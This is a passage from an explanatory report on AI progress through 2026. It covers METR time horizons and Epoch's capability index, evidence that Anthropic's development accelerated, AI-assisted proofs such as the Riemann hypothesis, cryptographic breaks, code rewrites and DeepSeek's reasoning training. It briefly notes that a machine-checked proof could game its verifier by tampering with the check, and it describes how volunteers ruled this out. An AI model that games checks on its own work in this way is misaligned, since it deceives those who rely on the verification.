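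Lewis argues that hours of human work, the units of time horizons, are not units of ability, even though they are real units with a real zero. The time people need seems to multiply as tasks get harder for them, so steady gains in skill would appear as exponential gains in hours. He notes that METR's engineers did maintenance work on its code about ten times as fast as outside contractors, yet few people would call them ten times as capable. If hours did measure ability, the upgrade from Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with one of 719, would oddly count as more progress than all earlier AI development.

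The ECI and the time horizon can therefore give opposite impressions of the same progress. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that held, a hypothetical model family that gained 10 points a year would look like this:

| | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 2 hours |
| After one year | 160 | 8 hours |
| After two years | 170 | 32 hours |

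Progress looks steady on the ECI, which rises by 10 points each year, but appears to accelerate sharply when measured by the horizon, which grows by 6 hours and then by 24.

Lewis also questions Epoch's finding that progress sped up around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, a finding that doesn't depend on which of those pictures is right. Epoch found the speed-up on three of the four measures it tried, including the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. But many new benchmarks appeared at the same time, mostly about maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis estimates that they had about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. METR's collection similarly joins very short tasks to longer ones. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore both show a speed-up because the tests changed, not the models, in which case their agreement is weak confirmation. Lewis calls his evidence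 far from conclusive, since progress could have sped up even if the new benchmarks discriminate better.

The best reply is that many claims about trends don't need a scale of ability. In METR's January note, one of the method's main authors defends a narrower conclusion about how fast the length of software and research tasks that models can do is growing. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so an error of a factor of two at one end of the range would change the average doubling time by less than a tenth. The claim that the doubling time has shortened is also about hours and dates, and it can be true or false whether or not ability has units. Lewis can fairly answer that people want to know about more than task lengths. He points out that as horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of programmers' productivity gave results ranging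 from a 20% loss to a heavily qualified 20% gain.

Despite the criticism, model rankings are reliable when the gaps between models are large, and Lewis accepts that the broad rise in the ECI would be much the same with a different σ. There is also good evidence that the length of software tasks models can complete has grown over several years, though this does not show growth in every kind of ability. Progress probably accelerated around 2024, but the evidence for this is weaker, and Epoch warns that the acceleration may be confined to work that programs can check, such as coding and maths.

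Claims about the last few months deserve much less confidence. For example, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) is about scores on a single index, and METR cautioned that the cause of the acceleration was uncertain. Claims that progress is slowing need the same scrutiny, especially if they rest on a saturated benchmark.

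## How fast have the models improved since 2019?

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, had a 50% time horizon of a few seconds. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months later. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
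| February 2019 | GPT-2 | A few seconds | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | – | 143 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 h 32 min | 147 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 150 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | 150 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 155 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | About 161 (unofficial) |
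| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 162 |
| By October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | – | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 174 |

Most of the ECI scores come from a dataset that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. The October scores come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. METR changed its task collection in January 2026, so earlier and later horizons are only roughly comparable.

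GPT-4 scored 13 points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in mid-2023. The best models of November 2026 score 48 points more than GPT-4. If a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale, which Lewis disputes, the second gain is more than three and a half times the first. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 142 in April 2026, about the same as o1 scored 16 months earlier, when o1 was the best model on the index.

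Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose even more visibly. Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025 and reported a top score of 8%. Another figure from early 2025 is 13.4%, but it may include a model released after their paper. From 8%, the top score rose 37 points in 15 months, to 44.7%, and another 30 in the next seven, to 74.2%. This comparison overstates recent progress, because Claude Fable 5.2 had tools and the models in the original paper did not. Scores also tend to climb fastest in the middle of a test's range, where many questions are close to the limit of what a model can answer.

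### From seven months to about four

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows a similar rate. The time horizon rose from a few seconds for GPT-2 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which is 11 or 12 doublings in six and a half years.

METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than either. METR sees no use in fitting an S-curve yet, because growth in the horizon had shown no sign of slowing towards a ceiling.

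METR estimated, using its January 2026 tasks, that the time horizon of models released since 2023 doubles every 131 days, or a little over four months. That is about sevenfold growth in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Roughly two-fifths of the drop from seven months is due to the enlarged task collection, which shortened the estimate from 165 days to 131.

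Comparing two individual models gives a faster but much less certain rate. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew fivefold in six months, doubling every two and a half months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide (5 to 66 hours), so the horizon could have doubled as slowly as every five months or as quickly as every five or six weeks.

On these figures, the 80% horizon seems to have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. It was 20 minutes for o3, as tdo noted when GPT-5 came out, and about an hour for Opus 4.6, according to Todd's spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In the ten months between the two models, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every three months and the 80% horizon roughly every six. This could mean that models were improving faster at tasks they sometimes complete than at tasks they complete reliably.

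A more mundane explanation is that Opus 4.6 failed a few easy tasks. In March, METR recalculated the figures with those failures counted as passes, and by those figures both horizons doubled in a little under four months.

After that, the models began to exceed the test's range. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate of at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Fox had already written that spring, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, "We've just lost our yardstick." METR's page also gives no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR advises against treating the page as a complete record of the strongest models.

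METR added much longer tasks in November to restore the measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. For example, when METR had them score philosophical arguments, they did not do as well as people.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study of whether progress had sped up since 2023. It used four measures:

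- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index that Epoch built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line with at most one bend. The other five curved upwards, some gently and some, like the hyperbola, steeply enough to reach infinity.

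A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date (June 2024 for the first round with the ECI) and measured the curve's error over the next six months. Then it added the next model and repeated the test. Epoch also left out observations in turn to check whether the choice of best curve depended on one or two models. To keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, it ran versions that used either only the main numbered releases or a value for every day.

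On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models had. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. It is therefore unclear whether progress changed to a new steady speed in 2024 or has been accelerating since then.

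Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The benchmark also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which is why Epoch is cautious about other kinds of work. Progress has also been fast on at least some other tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. But a game also has a clear win or loss, so this is weak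 evidence about work that is hard to score.

In its September update to the ECI part of the analysis, Epoch found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models also began with a jump of nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. If the slower trend had continued, the best model of June 2026 would have scored about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

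### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. According to Todd, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which uses a different set of benchmarks. Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

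Compared with the whole field, the new model looked much less unusual. Epoch had published no official score for it, but an outside estimate was about 161, which Todd thought slightly too high. Epoch's later trend line was at 159.5 on that date. A reader pointed out under Todd's essay that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it does not independently confirm or contradict them.

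The two results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind its competitors. When Opus 4.5 scored 150 in November 2025, the trend for the best models was already at 154. At least part of the apparent leap on Anthropic's chart was the company catching up.

Todd considered three other explanations. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it couldn't keep doing. Models might have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should continue. Or AI might have started to speed up Anthropic's research. Todd thought catching up and a large training run were the most plausible explanations, and proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also beat the trend on Epoch's index.

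GPT-5.5 Pro, released later in April, was only 1.6 points above the line, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, was only half a point above it. However, Epoch fitted the line partly to those two models. *The Fabled Fable 5*, a commentary from June, described Fable 5 as a bit above trend and not much of a surprise. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7, a less expensive model announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

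### The scores of autumn 2026

The records of November 2026 were further from Epoch's trend line. The trend reaches 168 when extended to the second week of November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. A score of 174 is six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, but just inside the interval.

Some of that excess may come from changes in the index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, Epoch had the same two models at 169 and 166. If top scores have drifted up by two or three points since Epoch drew its trend line, the November models were only about three months ahead of the trend. Measuring from GPT-5 is safer because Epoch always sets it at 150. The record rose 24 points from there in 15 months, or 19 a year. That is about 1.4 times the rate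 in Epoch's trend, although a calculation that ends on a new record tends to overstate the rate.

METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

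Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

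Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as confirmation that AI is already speeding up its own development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but he argues that including Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out. He was surprised that others were surprised, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

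There are good reasons to be more cautious than Mowshowitz. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and METR says that messier work may not have sped up as much. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. The next release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did fit the faster pace. METR's evaluation (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, though METR based this partly on information from Anthropic.

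A second acceleration at Anthropic looks likely. The evidence for the field as a whole is weaker because it depends heavily on a few releases in the autumn of 2026.

### Earlier predictions of a plateau

People have predicted a slowdown several times during this period. In 2024, Todd recalls, they were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall. The first reasoning models came out that September, and the rate of progress on the ECI more than doubled. Models without reasoning training also kept improving at their old pace for a while. GPT-4.5, the last of them on Epoch's list of record holders, was two points above the earlier, slower trend line in February 2025.

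GPT-5 prompted another round of doubts in August 2025. A commenter on tdo's post argued that its 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a forecast in which progress keeps accelerating. The commenter did not see how any model could reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by the end of the year, and was right. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about twice GPT-5's 50% horizon in November, and Opus 4.6 reached only about five times GPT-5's the following February. But the commenter was predicting that growth would not speed up dramatically, and the people who took GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation were much less accurate.

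After METR's January 2026 update, some analysts expected the doubling time to return to seven months by the end of the year. They reasoned that companies had been increasing spending on reinforcement learning from a low base and could not keep multiplying it. Time horizons can't be used to check this forecast, because the best models soon passed the range that METR could measure reliably. The ECI shows no such slowdown so far. The record score was about 160 when Todd wrote that spring that most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau, and it has risen by about 14 points since.

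Even so, the ECI scores that summer were reasonable evidence of a plateau. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July, scored slightly lower than Fable 5 had in June. By mid-August the record score was two points below the trend, or about seven weeks behind it, but by November it was six points above. The August and November records are both within Epoch's 90% prediction interval.

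## What is the most difficult work they have done?

Most benchmark questions have known answers, but in the second half of 2026 language models also solved problems that no expert had managed to solve, including the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The largest results are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but models have also broken a proposed security standard and rewritten programs of more than half a million lines. People's share of the work varies widely between cases.

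### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, the whole numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 that have exactly two divisors, 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to one trillion, and the formula overshoots by only 38,000. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how large this error can get, however far one counts.

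Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function in 1859. For s greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler had already found that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) × …

The two agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, as *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the guide at Dunn's request.

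Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and studied where it equals zero. Some of the zeros are easy to locate. The others all have a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann guessed that it is always exactly ½. Each of these zeros adds an error to the count of primes up to x, and that error grows roughly like x raised to the zero's real part. If every real part is ½, the total error cannot grow much faster than √x. Lowell Schoenfeld turned this into an exact bound in 1976, which allows an error of at most 1.1 million for the primes up to one trillion.

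Anthropic's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 failed. An employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), and the model instead proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are where Riemann expected them, up from a previous record of 41.6%. The model used 60 subagents and went through 650 failed ideas, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. The mathematician James Maynard saw no path from those methods to the full hypothesis.

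OpenAI published a different kind of partial result on 6 October. Its model had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, as the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). For primes up to a trillion, that is about 32 billion, which is too large to be useful. But nobody had previously been able to rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edge of the region.

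Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his timeline of the work starts with a method from OpenAI's October release and ends less than six weeks later. By Alpöge's account, he planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the right version of that setting for the real problem. Claude then did most of the final stage of the work. Sergei Stepanov's older proof of a related hypothesis depends on how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

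This is the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have needed the expert who guided it.

Alpöge wrote no conventional paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step of an argument follows from the ones before. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Such a proof can still be worthless if it proves a slightly different statement, exploits a bug in the checker or contains code that tampers with the check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled these out in about a day:

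1. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an inert copy of the proof that could not run any code of its own. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

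The proof is therefore more certain than most published mathematics, though hardly anyone can follow it. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Few people expected the result so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s.

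### Limits on what computers can do

Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and OpenAI released its own proof the same day. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, called the permanent and the determinant. Both involve picking one number from each row, never using a column twice, and multiplying the picks together. The permanent is the sum of these products for every possible choice of numbers. The determinant is the same sum, but with half of the products subtracted instead of added. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works both out for the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, and gets a permanent of 450 and a determinant of 0.

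The number of products grows from six for a 3×3 table to more than two quintillion for a 20×20 table. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate it in roughly n³ steps, where n is the number of rows. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so each extra row roughly doubles the work. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

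Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least

n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c, as Aaronson (2026) reports in different notation in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The exponent grows without limit, so no fixed power of n is enough. It grows very slowly, however. If c is 1, the exponent is 2.4 for a table with a million rows and reaches 10 only when the number of rows has more than 400 digits. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker. The true cost could still be anywhere between these bounds and 2^n.

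Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) credits the first proof to an internal research version of Claude. Both proofs have Lean versions, and Aaronson thinks they use similar techniques. Neither settles P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. An ordinary computer can manipulate the individual bits of a number, which may allow shortcuts that the theorem does not cover.

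Seven weeks earlier, a model had disproved two assumptions in the same field. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the obvious methods take about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the obvious methods take about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives methods that lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

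For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent would save less than 2% of the work, even with no extra overhead. The result matters because it removes the support for arguments that rely on the two assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two human authors simplified and strengthened. They had to understand the proof to do this, so in this case the people who checked the work could also explain it.

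Models have also settled questions about how fast common calculations can be done. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n³ steps with the school method, and Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. Many experts expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI proved in October that 9/4 is achievable and in November that no lower exponent is possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the second proof, because he had never expected proving a lower bound above 2 to be much easier than resolving P versus NP.

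### Hundreds of problems at once

A few impressive proofs could be luck, so it matters how often models fail. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people prepared the papers together with the model. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

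Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that on 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and had solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

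They estimate the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, once the failures are included. Even $11,000 is far less than the cost of employing a mathematician for a year.

The problems in such a release may be ones that happen to suit a machine. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to avoid this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. Some selection remains, because companies looking for publicity will aim at the most-discussed problems. OpenAI's 9% is probably a better guide to how a less famous problem would fare.

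Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share as djbinder did for AI, 78 out of 372, in the October release. These findings are evidence against the common explanation that AI succeeds because models are good at finding counterexamples, which a machine could do by searching, without much insight.

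Mathematicians' reactions also suggest that the models did more than brute-force search. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two problems deeply creative. He recognised one of his favourite techniques in both, though the problems "could not be farther apart". These proofs also relied heavily on human work, since the model found new uses for a method that Sauer and others had developed.

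### Breaking codes

In July, Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and experts had studied it for two years without finding the flaw. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that the model, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

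The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut that work by a factor of about 18 quintillion. Nobody had put HAWK into use. Its designers withdrew it the next day, which is good evidence that the attack was sound. The humans may have contributed mostly persistence. Willison quotes one prompt, a reminder to Claude that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

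Two records for breaking RSA, an older and very widely used system, depended less on new ideas. An RSA key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the key. Since 2020, the largest public challenge number anyone had factored was 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent on 3 September, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September.

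The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes. Weis concluded that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys. The engineering was difficult and had practical consequences, whereas Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results.

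### Rewriting large programs

The biggest software projects are also more impressive for their scale than for their originality. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a person could read carefully.

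GitHub's project was larger and took longer. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer directed most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. That estimate comes from someone closely involved, and nobody repeated the project without AI to check it.

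Rewriting a program is an unusually well-defined job because the new version should do what the old one does, and engineers can check this by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. Designing a new product involves decisions that can't be checked this way, so these projects are weaker evidence that a model could have built Bun or Copilot from scratch.

### Where the successes stop

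In nearly all of these cases, a computer could test all or much of the result. That allows a model to make many attempts and discard the failures, as Claude did with its 650 ideas in August. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, which depends on automatic scoring. In every case people had chosen the target, whether a conjecture, a security standard or a program to copy. The results are much weaker evidence about tasks where success is a matter of opinion, or where the hard part is deciding what to work on.

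Many well-defined problems are still open too. In late November they included P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem, according to Yam News. All are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. In September, an OpenAI model solved another of the seven by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for the movement of fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about where that proof came from, but OpenAI denied them.

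The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis shows that a problem being unsolved is weak evidence that models will never solve it. After the November proofs, the probability on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low.

The search for unusual elliptic curves better illustrates a limit. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions, such as x = 3 and y = 5. A curve's rank measures how plentiful these solutions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). But the searches relied on a technique that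 Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. More searches like these may find a curve of rank 33, but they will not show whether ranks have a maximum, which is what mathematicians most want to know.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the whole effort in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The proxy worked well in the past because a person who solved a great problem nearly always understood something new and could teach it to others. Alpöge's 17-million-line proof, released ten weeks after the declaration, has so far provided little of that understanding.

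Aaronson has less sympathy for people who wish the companies had left the problems alone, but he shares the concern about understanding. He expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October papers could do many new things with them. Understanding them may take a while. One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, he quotes her first impressions of OpenAI's proof. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask Astra to piece together basic claims scattered throughout it.

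## What did training models to reason add?

Training models to reason has made them much more likely to solve a hard mathematics or programming problem on a single attempt. In an experiment that DeepSeek published in 2025, a model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. They also disagree about how much recent progress came from using more computation for each answer.

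### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

DeepSeek is the best public example because it described its method in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain how they trained R1-Zero, the predecessor of DeepSeek-R1. They started from a pretrained model and gave it no examples of good reasoning. Each training step had four parts:

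1. The training program picked 32 questions with checkable answers.
2. The model made 16 attempts at each question, writing its reasoning between one pair of markers and its final answer between another.
3. A program scored each attempt on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had used the markers properly.
4. The training program adjusted the model's parameters to make the better attempts at each question more probable and the worse ones less probable.

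DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same question:

A = (r − mean)/standard deviation,

where r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

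| Right attempts out of 8 | A for each right attempt | A for each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure has a large effect. If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

The same A applies to every token in an attempt, because the program can't identify which step led to the right answer. A pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the key idea. Over many questions, though, habits that are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones become more probable.

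One such habit was writing longer answers. R1-Zero's grew steadily during training, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although the score did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The researchers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and both accuracy and length jumped.

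R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further training on examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero, but it was much better at following instructions.

### Paying for accuracy

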